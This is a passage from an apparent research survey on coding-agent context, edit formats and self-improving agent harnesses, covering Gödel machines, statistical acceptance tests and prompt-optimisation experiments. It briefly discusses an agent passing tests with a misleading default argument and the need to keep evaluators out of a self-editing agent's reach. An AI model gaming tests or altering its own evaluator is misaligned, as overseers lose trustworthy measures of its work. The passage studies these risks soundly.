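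None of these differences is statistically significant, and the shortened versions had an unfair advantage because they revealed where to make the change. The difference in token use is much clearer, at 94,000 input tokens per solved repair with whole files and 19,000 with the functions alone.

Surrounding code seems to matter more when an agent writes something new. *Rivet* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of writing a function that checks whether a value can be stored in the JSON data format. A search for similar text finds other code about JSON, but it can miss the project's helper functions and the places that will call the new function. The agent might then duplicate a helper or write a function that returns the wrong kind of value.

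Rivet therefore starts with a few files that match the task by wording, related vocabulary or import links. It then follows links in the code from these files to the definitions they use, the places that call them and the relevant configuration. If this material exceeds the limit, Rivet shortens pieces to a signature or a brief summary before dropping any.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, Rivet beat eight other methods in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and limit, by an average of 4 to 5 points over the best of them. GPT-5-mini with Rivet did better than GPT-5 without it, at about a fifth of the cost. The results of Sam-Bodden and Pan and colleagues are probably compatible, because you can see which helpers a function uses only once it has been written. But Rivet's limits are less than 1% of a current window, so the experiment shows how best to fill a small context and leaves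 open whether the context should be small.

### The same repairs with and without the whole repository

Jiang and colleagues made the best case for omitting search. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the whole program, trimmed where necessary, and no tools. The model wrote eight candidate fixes for each task, and a fixed procedure chose one by running tests and taking a majority vote. This method solved 38% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32% for carefully tuned agent harnesses using the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.8% with the same method.

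Without the final selection by tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 9% to 32% when the prompt told it to copy out the relevant code and reason in steps before writing a fix. Copying out the code is itself a kind of search within the context window. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method costs more than an agent, and that the best agents of the time, which used stronger coding models, still beat Gemini 1.5 Pro.

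*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) came to the opposite conclusion. The small model GPT-5-nano solved 31 of 100 tasks as an agent in mini-SWE-agent, where a whole run usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. It solved none when given a single input of 64,000 tokens that included every necessary file, and one attempt to write a patch.

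They interpret this as a failure to reason over long inputs. However, the model also lost its tools and the chance to correct mistakes when its input grew. Without a single-attempt test on short inputs, the effects of these changes can't be separated. Many of the patches had wrong line numbers or referred to files that didn't exist. Jiang and colleagues avoided many of these errors by having the model quote the text to be replaced, and by generating and testing eight candidates.

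The two experiments suggest that a long input can replace searching on ordinary repairs if the harness handles editing and checking well. Both used models that developers have since replaced, so results may differ with newer ones. Other comparisons suggest that the way a harness supplies code affects token use more than the success rate. *ContextSniper* (Luk, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) added a code index and a filter for long outputs to an existing agent. This halved the agent's token use, while the number of solved tasks differed by one in 50. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) ran two models in three harnesses each. The tokens used per solved task varied by up to 40 times, but each model's success rate varied by no more than 8 points.

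### When the agent doesn't know what to look for

Every search starts from a name, a phrase or a description, and some tasks don't supply one. For example, before writing a function that formats dates, an agent should check whether the program already has one. If the existing function is called `prettify` and is in a file about invoices, nothing in the task points to it, so the agent may well write a duplicate. Similarly, a contradiction between two settings may be obvious only to someone who reads both.

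The strongest reason to load the whole program is that the model can then notice an existing function, whereas a model that searches must first guess that the function exists. Jiang and colleagues expect this advantage to grow as models get better at using long inputs. Qin and Xie recorded runs in which searching agents often missed every file they needed.

A model may not notice similar code even when all of it is in the input. The older models tested on LONGCODEU often missed such similarities in long inputs, though newer ones would probably do better. A good test would plant duplicate code in a large program and compare a current model that reads the whole program with one that searches it.

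The argument is especially strong for self-editing. An agent told to improve its own harness isn't given a function name or a bug description, so it has little to search for. Most harnesses are probably also small enough to load in full.

### Keeping the input outside the window

An agent can also work through a long input without loading all of it into its context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes a system in which the harness stores the input as a variable in a running Python session. The harness gives the model only the question, the input's length and a short extract. The model writes code to search the variable or extract pieces of it, and the harness runs the code and returns a shortened version of the printed output. The code can also send pieces to another model, including in a loop, and store the answers in other variables. The session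 ends when the model sets the variable for the final answer.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) gives the instructions for one such system. The model can call a function, `llm_query`, that sends a single text to another model, or a batched version that sends many at once. Printed output is cut off at 20,000 characters. For the `send` example, the model could write a loop that goes through all 300 files, keeps those containing the word "send" and asks another model whether each one refers to the right function and which account is available there. The main window would hold only the code and the collected answers. The loop would also continue through all the calls, whereas Xu's agent stopped after two thirds of them.

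Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on multiple-choice questions about code repositories, with inputs from 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.

| Method, all with GPT-5 | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Input in the window | 24 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in the window | 18 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64 |
| Agent that summarises as it reads | 58 |
| Recursive model, no calls to other models | 58 |
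| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62 |
| Recursive model, two levels | 66 |
| Recursive model, three levels | 58 |

The first two scores are a poor measure of how well GPT-5 reads, because its window held only 272,000 tokens and some inputs didn't fit. It is more useful to compare the methods that could handle every input. Moving the input to a file was enough to bring OpenCode up to the level of the recursive models, so most of the benefit on code questions comes from letting the model search the input with a program. The scores all differ by multiples of two points, which suggests that the test had about 50 questions, too few to rule out chance as the reason for a difference between 58% and 66%.

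Calls to other models made a much bigger difference on an artificial task that involves comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, even though the 32,000-token input fitted easily in its context window. OpenCode scored 4.8 with a file, and the recursive model scored 58 with one level of calls and 76 with three. Finding all the duplicated functions in a program requires the same kind of comparison. But the open model Qwen3-Coder did worse on the code questions with each added level, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent syntax errors.

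Files can hold an agent's history as well as its code, and a self-editing system called Meta-Harness reads its past runs in this way.

### What compaction loses

Many agents keep their whole history in the context window and must eventually summarize it. According to *ChainSWE* (2026), the agent OpenHands does this automatically when it reaches the window's limit, while Anthropic's Claude Code also hands parts of the work to sub-agents.

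Zhang and colleagues point out that compaction depends on some early details being safe to discard. Their summarising agent did well on the code questions, where a few facts usually decide the answer, but it scored no better than GPT-5 alone on the pair-comparison task.

Sam-Bodden measured what summaries of code leave out, using 45 questions from the projects' tests about how certain classes behave. A model answered 27 correctly from the source code but only 4 from a summary, whether a small model or Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written the summary. The summaries were about a sixth as long as the code, and longer ones might preserve more.

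Suppose compaction happens when the agent has updated 27 of the 40 calls to `send`. If the summary records only that the agent was updating the callers, it leaves out which 13 remain. The agent can recover by searching again, as long as the new search finds all of them. Keeping a checklist in a file is safer because compaction doesn't change files.

### Writing the change into the files

The agent still has to turn its decisions into edits. If it rewrites all 40 files, it has to output 12,000 lines, or 120,000 tokens, to change 40 lines. That is almost the limit for a single answer, and the agent could accidentally alter any of the lines it meant to keep. Rewriting can still be more reliable for short files. The developers of the code editor Cursor found that it worked better than diffs for files under 400 lines.

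In search-and-replace, the model quotes the old text and writes the new text. If each edit has three lines of old text and three of new, the 40 edits take about 2,400 tokens. The quoted text must match the file exactly, including spaces, and occur only once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tests this format and others by having a program, rather than a model, write correct edits. Search-and-replace reproduced the intended file in only 81 to 94% of cases. In one collection of 97 edits, it failed 11 times, always because the quoted text appeared in several places. A harness can detect this and have the model quote more lines.

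A diff specifies an edit by line number and lists the lines to remove and add. The line numbers make the location unambiguous, but models often get them wrong. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model did better with diffs that follow function boundaries, and better still when it could choose between a diff and a full rewrite.

The widest comparison comes from a security researcher who writes as _can1357 (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*. He introduced small errors into files from React, a widely used JavaScript library, and had sixteen models repair them with three editing tools. One was the patch format used by Codex and another was search-and-replace. The third was his own invention, which labels each line with a number and a short code computed from its content:

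11:a3|function hello() {

The model names the label and writes the new line without having to reproduce the old line. If the file has changed in the meantime, the code no longer matches and the harness rejects the edit.

The patch format was the worst for nearly every model. About half of Grok 4's patches failed to apply. A smaller model, Grok Code Fast 1, repaired 6.7% of the files with patches and 68.3% with line labels. For most models, the labels did at least as well as search-and-replace, and Gemini 3 Flash gained 5 points. The inventor of the line labels ran this comparison and so is not a neutral judge. The edits were also about the easiest an agent will meet, because the task descriptions named both the file and the function. Even so, a tenfold improvement for an unchanged model shows that a poor editing tool can hide much of a model's ability. A self-editing agent could make this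 kind of change to its own harness, as the agent of Robeyns and colleagues did when it replaced its tool for overwriting whole files.

The reliability of each edit matters more as the number of edits grows. If each of 40 edits has a 99% chance of being right and the chances are independent, all 40 are right 67% of the time. At 90%, all 40 are right 1.5% of the time. A harness can report an edit that fails to apply so that the agent can retry it, but the agent gets no such report for a call it never found.

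Language servers can also make edits. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent with tools that find every reference to a function and replace a function's body by name. Many servers can rename a function throughout a program in one step. But in Xu's tests of renaming across several files, agents that used a server to find the places to change, then edited each one themselves, failed three quarters of the time because they missed a call. Agents with `grep` succeeded every time. A more complete server closed most of the gap. Some of it remained because a rename also has to change comments and strings, which servers don't include among a function's references. An automatic rename wouldn't help with `send`, because each call needs its own account.

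In a language that checks types before the program runs, such as Java, the most dependable way to find the calls may be to add the new argument to the definition first and then compile. The compiler reports every call that lacks the argument, including those the agent would never have thought to search for. Python reports a missing argument only when the call runs, so if the tests exercise 32 of the 40 calls, the errors in the other eight go unnoticed until a user reaches them.

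An agent can also pass both checks with a shortcut that looks reasonable. If it gives the new argument a default value, such as the company's own account, the program still compiles and the tests pass, but the old calls charge the company for its customers' messages.

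## Theory of a fixed model that rewrites its own program

An edit can pass every test and still make a program worse, as the default value for `send` would. A self-editing agent therefore needs a good reason to keep a change to its own harness. The strictest standard is a mathematical proof that the change helps. Practical systems instead measure performance on a sample of tasks, which can mislead in ways statisticians understand well.

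### Proof before every rewrite

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with one part that works on its tasks, however badly, and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, its own code and whatever is known about its environment. Another axiom defines the *utility function*, which assigns a value to future success and accounts for the computation used.

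The proof searcher generates replacement programs together with attempted proofs. Each proof must show that switching to the replacement now has a higher expected utility than keeping the current program. Once the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine switches, which may replace the proof searcher too. The proof doesn't always require calculating either utility. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine, it may be enough to show that the time saved over the machine's lifetime exceeds the time spent making the change.

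If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching for a better one. A proof that switching now is better therefore also rules out waiting for a later discovery, which is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal. This optimality depends on the axioms and the initial proof searcher. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements whose usefulness it can't prove. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs need more time or memory than it has.

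A proof that adding "Run the tests before you submit" to an agent's prompt improves the agent would have to derive how billions of weights respond to that sentence on every task users might bring, and nobody has axioms for those tasks. A Gödel machine can handle randomness, because it can reason about probabilities. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to modeling a complex learning system and constructing a proof from that model.

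Practical systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, instead run the edited agent on test tasks. They lose the certainty of Schmidhuber's proof, which also covers the effect of a rewrite on all later rewrites. A test score measures only how well the new version does on tasks like those in the test.

### How far rewriting can take a fixed model

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask whether an agent with fixed weights must eventually stop improving. They assume a quality score between 0 and 1 and suppose that revision round t raises the expected score by at least ηₜ. If the starting score is V₀, the gains can't add up to more than the room that is left:

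η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.6 can gain 0.02 at most 20 times, so its gains must eventually shrink toward zero.

If the agent can reach only a fixed set of patches, the best of them may limit its score to well below 1. A change to the harness might enlarge that set. In an example from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, an agent can't tell whether its patches work because one test passes or fails at random. It writes a script that isolates the test, which lets it check patches in every later round that it couldn't check before. Its score might level off near 0.7 and then climb toward 0.8 once it has the script. They write V*(W) for the best score that a model with weights W could reach with any harness it builds. Rewriting the harness can bring the agent closer to V*(W), but only a change to the model's weights or architecture can take it further.

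The argument assumes that harness rewrites can enlarge the set of reachable patches and that V*(W) limits every harness the model could build. Nobody has measured either. The first assumption is plausible because the line-labelling edit tool raised one unchanged model's repair rate tenfold. However, a person invented that tool, so the example doesn't show that a model can find such improvements itself.

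The second assumption is harder to interpret. A score that can't exceed 1 always has a ceiling, but the theory gives no way to calculate how far below 1 it is. The ceiling also depends on the computing budget. Even a weak model could write a harness that tests every possible patch in order of length. With unlimited time, the harness would find any patch that passes the tests, so V*(W) would hardly depend on W. The limit is therefore meaningful only for a stated amount of computing. It also stops applying if the harness can retrain the model or call a stronger one. If the score has no maximum, as with requests handled per second, the inequality no longer implies that the gains must shrink.

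Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also conclude that running several agents and keeping the best answer can't raise the ceiling, which their proof defines as the highest score on any single task. The conclusion doesn't hold for the average success rate. If one agent solves half the tasks and a second solves the other half, a harness that recognises the right answers solves all of them.

Their data are consistent with gains levelling off but can't confirm the cause. They had agents revise patches for 55 GitHub issues over four rounds and scored each patch by the share of tests it passed. With Claude Sonnet, the best score so far rose by an average of 15.6 points in the first revision, 6.8 in the second and 2.9 in the third. Some of this decline is automatic, because solved tasks can't improve and the unsolved ones are harder. They also examined 401 real programming sessions with AI help. In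 70% of those with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of changed code fell over the session, but sessions from before AI tools show the same pattern. Neither data set isolates the effect of an agent rewriting its harness.

They propose, but haven't run, a direct test that gives the same model four harnesses. The first has no tools, the second lets the agent run tests, the third also lets it search code, and the fourth lets it write and keep its own tools. If pass@k doesn't rise from one harness to the next, these harnesses don't expand the set of problems the agent can solve.

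### Repairs must outweigh damage

An agent usually designs an edit by studying its failures, so it can easily overlook the effect on tasks it already solves. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, split the change in the average score into two parts:

change = L + (1 − Z) × R

Here Z is the current failure rate, L is the contribution from tasks the agent currently fails, and R is the average change on tasks it currently solves. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks. An edit that repairs 6 of the 30 failures and breaks 4 of the 70 successes raises the score by 2 points. If it breaks 7 instead, the score falls by 1 point. Results vary between runs, so a task the agent solves 80% of the time counts 80% toward the solved group and 20% toward the failed one.

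To guarantee an improvement, Cai and colleagues set a limit δ on the average size of the changes to solved tasks and require L to exceed (1 − Z) × δ. In the example, a limit of 5% means repairs must add more than 3.5 points. Their validation rule estimates both quantities on a sample of tasks and accepts an edit only if some gain remains after allowing for measurement error. The guaranteed gains add up over successive edits as long as the error bounds hold at every step and the system collects fresh reference data after each accepted edit.

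This rule creates a ceiling of its own, because it always deducts the full permitted damage. With a limit of 10%, an agent that solves 91% of its tasks has 9 points left to gain, but the rule deducts 9.1. It would therefore reject even an edit that repaired every failure and broke nothing. Cai and colleagues avoid this with a second rule that deducts the damage measured for each candidate. But smaller gains still take more testing to confirm. For a fixed failure rate, they prove that the worst-case number of test runs grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the current score and the maximum. (The gap can shrink while the failure rate stays fixed because failed tasks may earn partial credit.)

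In a test on 288 outputs from a model proposing edits to a harness for data-science problems, a rule of this kind accepted only two. In separate tests, between 26% and 39% of the outputs from each method of generating edits appeared to meet the experiment's target. That target allowed an average change of 50% on solved tasks, so meeting it didn't guarantee an overall gain. Further runs confirmed that one rejected edit had improved the success rate on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points, but the 48 validation tasks had not provided enough evidence to accept it.

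The theory assumes that the mix of user tasks stays the same whichever version of the agent is running. This assumption can fail if users bring harder jobs to a better agent. A 2% average change on solved tasks can also hide a 40% loss on a group that makes up 5% of them. The guarantee applies only to the score, so if the tests accept the default value for `send`, it counts as a repair under the rule.

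### Why the highest score misleads

In the earlier example with 50 tasks, the best of fifteen useless edits seemed to gain about 5 points. That example counted only the variation between runs on the same tasks. The illusion is larger if the agent scores each candidate on its own random sample of tasks. Suppose it does this for 20 useless edits, with 60 tasks each and a true success rate of 70%. The standard error of one score is

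√(0.7 × 0.3 / 60) = 0.059

or about 6 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore appear to solve about 81% of tasks, an 11-point improvement that doesn't exist. With 200 candidates, the illusion grows to between 15 and 16 points. Using 240 tasks instead of 60 would only halve it.

Choosing by score can also miss a real improvement. If one of the 20 candidates has a true success rate of 73%, it will have the highest score only about 12% of the time. Otherwise, the agent discards it and keeps a useless edit.

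Many self-editing systems keep a new candidate whenever it scores higher than the current version, a rule known as *greedy acceptance*. The same problem arises one edit at a time, because a useless edit has nearly an even chance of scoring higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to testing many hypotheses on one data set and reporting whichever look significant.

### Acceptance as a bet

PACE, published in June 2026, replaces greedy acceptance with a statistical test. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the test counts only those on which one version succeeds and the other fails. If the new version is no better, it should succeed on at most half of these.

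The test starts with a wealth of 1 and treats each disagreement as a bet, staking half its current wealth on the new version. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The test accepts the edit once the wealth reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one early loss, the new version needs ten wins.

For an edit with no effect, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the expected wealth stays at 1. *Ville's inequality* limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, or 5%. More generally, a threshold of 1/α limits the chance of accepting a useless edit to α. The limit applies to the entire sequence of bets, so the agent can check after every task and stop at any time. A conventional 5% test doesn't allow this, because each additional check is another chance to accept a useless edit.

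ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that edited their own prompts. In an experiment on school mathematics, the starting prompt included a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. Greedy acceptance kept an average of three or more edits per run, and 30 to 42% of them failed to raise accuracy on fresh problems. PACE kept only the real improvement. In a second experiment, with no planted improvement, greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and the smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy. PACE kept fewer than one edit per run. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring strong evidence, while betting mainly lets the test stop early.

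Strong evidence requires many test tasks when the improvement is small. Suppose an edit raises the success rate from 70% to 75% and the two versions disagree on a fifth of the tasks. The new version then wins 62.5% of the disagreements. If the test stakes half its wealth each time, the wealth tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than 63%. Staking a quarter lets the wealth grow, but the test still typically needs about 95 disagreements, or 475 tasks. An agent with 60 test tasks would usually reject this edit.

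### Errors over a whole run

PACE limits the error for each candidate separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless edits could still accept five on average. The guarantee also holds only if each new disagreement is a fair bet given everything that came before. Reusing the same tasks can violate this condition, since the model may have designed the edit in response to earlier results on them. ZayxShawn tests the effect of reuse only by experiment.

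Wu and colleagues limit the chance of accepting even one useless edit during a run. One of their schedules divides a total error allowance δ among the tests, giving test k a share of δ / (k(k + 1)). With a 5% allowance, the first test gets 2.5% and the twentieth gets about 0.012%. In a betting test, the twentieth edit would have to raise the wealth to 8,400, instead of the 20 required if that test had the full 5%. This makes the agent less likely to accept a useless edit, but also makes it harder for a useful one to pass.

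In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) set the less strict goal of limiting the expected share of accepted edits that are unacceptably worse. In their method, TRUST, accepting edits allows later tests to be more lenient. TRUST also requires stronger evidence when a task may have appeared in an earlier test. In experiments on question answering and programming, 45.59% of the edits kept by greedy acceptance were no better than the version they replaced, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The guarantee holds only if reusing tasks inflates scores by no more than an amount the experimenter chooses in advance, and there is no simple way to check this in a real system.

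None of these tests helps the model think of better edits, and Wu and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee finding any improvement. They also require that the agent can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the error allowance remains. A Gödel machine could rewrite even its proof searcher once it had proved that the change was useful, but an agent that relies on a statistical test must not change the test. Its developers therefore have to keep the evaluator, data and record where its editing tools can't reach them.

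## Experiments in which agents rewrite their prompts

Systems that rewrite prompts differ mainly in how much information the model gets from each attempt before making the next change, and in whether they test that change.

### From scores to explanations

Early methods gave the model little more than scores. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPRO as a method in which a model reads earlier prompts with their scores and proposes better ones. Promptbreeder, which *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) cites as a form of "prompt evolution", had the model rewrite both its prompts and the instructions it used to produce them.

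A score of 62% gives no hint whether the agent misread the question, searched for the wrong thing or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, point out that the record of a run is already text, including compiler errors that scoring usually reduces to a zero. Their system shows these records to a model. It starts with one short prompt and two sets of training tasks, one for learning and one for choosing between prompts, then repeats four steps:

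1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the agent on a small batch of learning tasks.
2. Give a model the prompt, the records of the runs, the scores and any written feedback. The model works out which instructions led to the successes and failures, then writes a revised prompt.
3. Run the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the average score doesn't rise.
4. Otherwise, score it on every task in the second set and add it to the pool.

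When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the second set.

The first step sometimes picks a prompt whose average score isn't the highest. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA ignores C, because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. It then picks A with a probability of three quarters and B with one quarter, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. B has a poor average, but it may contain an instruction that A lacks. On four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the prompt with the highest average raised it by 6.1.

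One of the test systems answers questions that need two searches. Its starting prompt for the second search was a one-line request for a query. GEPA's final version is about a page long and includes the instruction to target whatever the first search missed. For example, if the first search found the population of one parish and the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region.

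Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA with two small models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. They compared it with MIPROv2, which chooses instructions and worked examples together, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. They scored all three methods on held-out tasks.

| Benchmark (score in %) | Qwen3 8B, start | GRPO | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
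|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
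| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. The gains vary widely and are largest on HotpotQA, where the starting prompt didn't explain the purpose of the second search and a page of text could. On competition mathematics, changing Qwen's weights worked better than changing its prompt. GPT-4.1 Mini's 10-point gain there is three problems on a 30-problem test.

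Most of the improvement carried over to another model. Prompts that GEPA developed entirely with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Much of the text in these prompts therefore seems to describe the task rather than compensate for one model's tendencies.

The experiment also produced a misleading best score. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different lines of revision scored 28.2% on IFBench with Qwen, 8.7 points below the starting prompt. The starting prompt was also a candidate, so the merged prompt must have scored at least as well on the tasks used to choose between them. The drop didn't show up on those tasks, either by chance or because they differed from the test tasks.

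*HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tasks to propose a revision, to accept it and, where the benchmark is large enough, to make the final choice, so that prompts don't fit the development tasks too closely. A revision scores +1 for each acceptance task it repairs and −1 for each one it breaks, and is kept only if its average score exceeds a set margin. When GPT-5 wrote database queries and Python functions, the resulting prompts raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 7.6 percentage points. GEPA and the other prompt optimizers gained less with about the same number of runs.

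### Adding lessons one at a time

GEPA rewrites a whole prompt at each step, which works for a page of text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when the text is long. Its example is Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task. Zhang and colleagues ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and a file system.

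| Notes in the prompt | Length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 63.7 |
| After 60 steps | 18,282 | 66.7 |
| One step later | 122 | 57.1 |

In one run, the model dropped more than 99% of its 18,282 tokens of notes in a single rewrite, and the agent then did worse than with no notes. The notes had fit easily in the context window. The loss came from asking the model to write everything out again, including the parts it had no reason to change. One run doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

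Zhang and colleagues' own system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate lessons and updates it without ever having the model rewrite the whole text. Each lesson has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or done harm. A lesson might be that a music app returns its search results one page at a time. The model plays three roles. As Generator, it attempts a task and marks which lessons were useful or misleading. As Reflector, it draws conclusions from the attempt. As Curator, it turns these conclusions into a few new entries, which an ordinary program adds to the playbook. The program also removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

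The main tests used the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles. Besides AppWorld, they covered assigning one of 139 types to figures in company filings (FiNER), financial calculations (Formula), medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) and database queries (BIRD-SQL). In the table, "with answers" means the Reflector had access to the correct answers to the training tasks.

| Benchmark (score in %) | Start | GEPA, with answers | ACE, with answers | ACE, without answers |
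|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, average of four measures | 42.4 | 46.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 71.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| DDXPlus | 75.2 | 76.4 | 90.2 | – |
| BIRD-SQL | 47.8 | 52.2 | 52.9 | – |

ACE's lead over GEPA is large except on database queries, where it is less than a point. Zhang and colleagues also found gains with GPT-5.1 and two other open models, though Llama-3.3-70B, the smallest of these, gained only 2.4 points on FiNER. On AppWorld, a simpler version of ACE, with no separate Reflector and only one pass through the training tasks, still gained 12.7 of the full method's 17 points.

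The last column shows how much the gains depend on feedback. On AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code runs or crashes, so it learned nearly as much without the answers as with them. On FiNER, the agent labels financial figures and a wrong label causes no error, so almost all of the gain disappeared without the answers. When ACE learned without answers while working through the FiNER test itself, its score fell to 67.3%, below the starting point.

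ACE adds lessons to the prompt without testing them first, so mistaken lessons go into the prompt too. Skipping the test saves a lot of computing. Preparing the AppWorld prompt took 39 million input tokens with ACE and 204 million with GEPA. Zhang and colleagues measured the harm from bad lessons by having the Reflector deliberately give harmful advice on FiNER. Bad advice at every fifth step lowered the final score from 78.3% to 76.1%, and bad advice at every step lowered it to 66.7%. The method therefore tolerates a fair number of bad lessons as long as the good ones outnumber them.

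### Rewriting the description of the agent loop

Lee and colleagues had a model rewrite a prompt that describes an entire team of agents. The prompt specifies each agent's role and instructions, the information each one passes on (its "contract") and the order of the steps. Their system, Recursive Harness Self-Improvement, does not change the harness's program code, unlike the agents in the next section.

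The agent attempts a task with the current description and produces a code repository. A second model compares this repository with the one from the previous round and picks the better one or declares a tie. A third model then uses the description and all past verdicts to write the next version, without seeing the criteria behind the verdicts. Each round needs only one new attempt and one comparison, which takes much less compute than testing a pool of candidates.

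Lee and colleagues tested this on 30 machine-learning research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. A language model generated the tasks from job advertisements, and each required working code, a written report, figures and a file of measurements. The only judges were GPT-5.5 at its maximum reasoning effort and Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 at one setting below its maximum. They read the required files, with long ones cut short, and compared them on six criteria, including rigour, reproducibility and presentation.

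The improved agents ran at "high" effort, a lower setting than those they were compared with. After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the same model at maximum effort on 20 of the 30 tasks. Opus 4.7 outperformed its own maximum-effort setting after one round, and Opus 4.8 did so after two. The best-known figure, a cost reduction of up to 60%, comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with "ultracode", a setting that adds Anthropic's built-in workflow for several agents. Compared with maximum effort, the saving was 23% for Opus 4.8, 18% for Opus 4.7 and 7% for Sonnet 4.6.

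Those savings appear to cover only the run with the finished description. Since each description is written for a single task, a user would also have to pay for the earlier attempts at it. The final Opus 4.8 run cost 1.69 times as much as a plain run at "high" effort, and ultracode cost 4.15 times as much. If the two earlier attempts each cost about as much as the final one, the total is roughly 5.1 times the cost of the plain run, not counting the judging and rewriting. The improved agent also had three attempts at the task, while its opponents had one.

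It is also unclear how much the verdicts contributed to the gain. The text changed most in the first revision, which turned a general description for the field into one for the specific task. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the history contains no verdicts at that point. Much of the gain could therefore come from fitting the instructions to the task, which a model can do without feedback. The same judging procedure also guided the revisions and decided the final result, so some of the wins may reflect the kind of writing these judges prefer. Scores from hidden tests or human researchers would help show whether they do.

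The experiment also fits the idea that a fixed model can improve only so much. Even with its improved description, Sonnet 4.6 didn't consistently match Opus 4.7 at ordinary "high" effort.

### One attempt at each task

Most of these gains come from tasks that the system could attempt more than once. A deployed agent often can't repeat a job, because it has already sent the email or changed the database. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, studies agents that see each task only once and have to apply what they learn to the next one.

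An agent in this position has trouble working out whether a failure came from a bad lesson in the playbook, a missing lesson, a chance mistake or a faulty test. GEPA can run the old and new prompts on the same tasks and compare the results, but an agent with one attempt can't. If a lesson lowered the success rate from 70% to 65%, an agent would need to attempt about 1,400 tasks with the lesson and another 1,400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. ACE instead relies on the model's judgment of which lessons helped.

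Hu first tried to improve ACE by letting the component that edits the prompt keep its own notes from task to task. Neither of two versions reliably beat the ACE-style system it was based on, even though one had made repeated practice attempts beforehand. Hu then ran ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark whose tasks have less in common, and found no consistent improvement over agents that did no learning.

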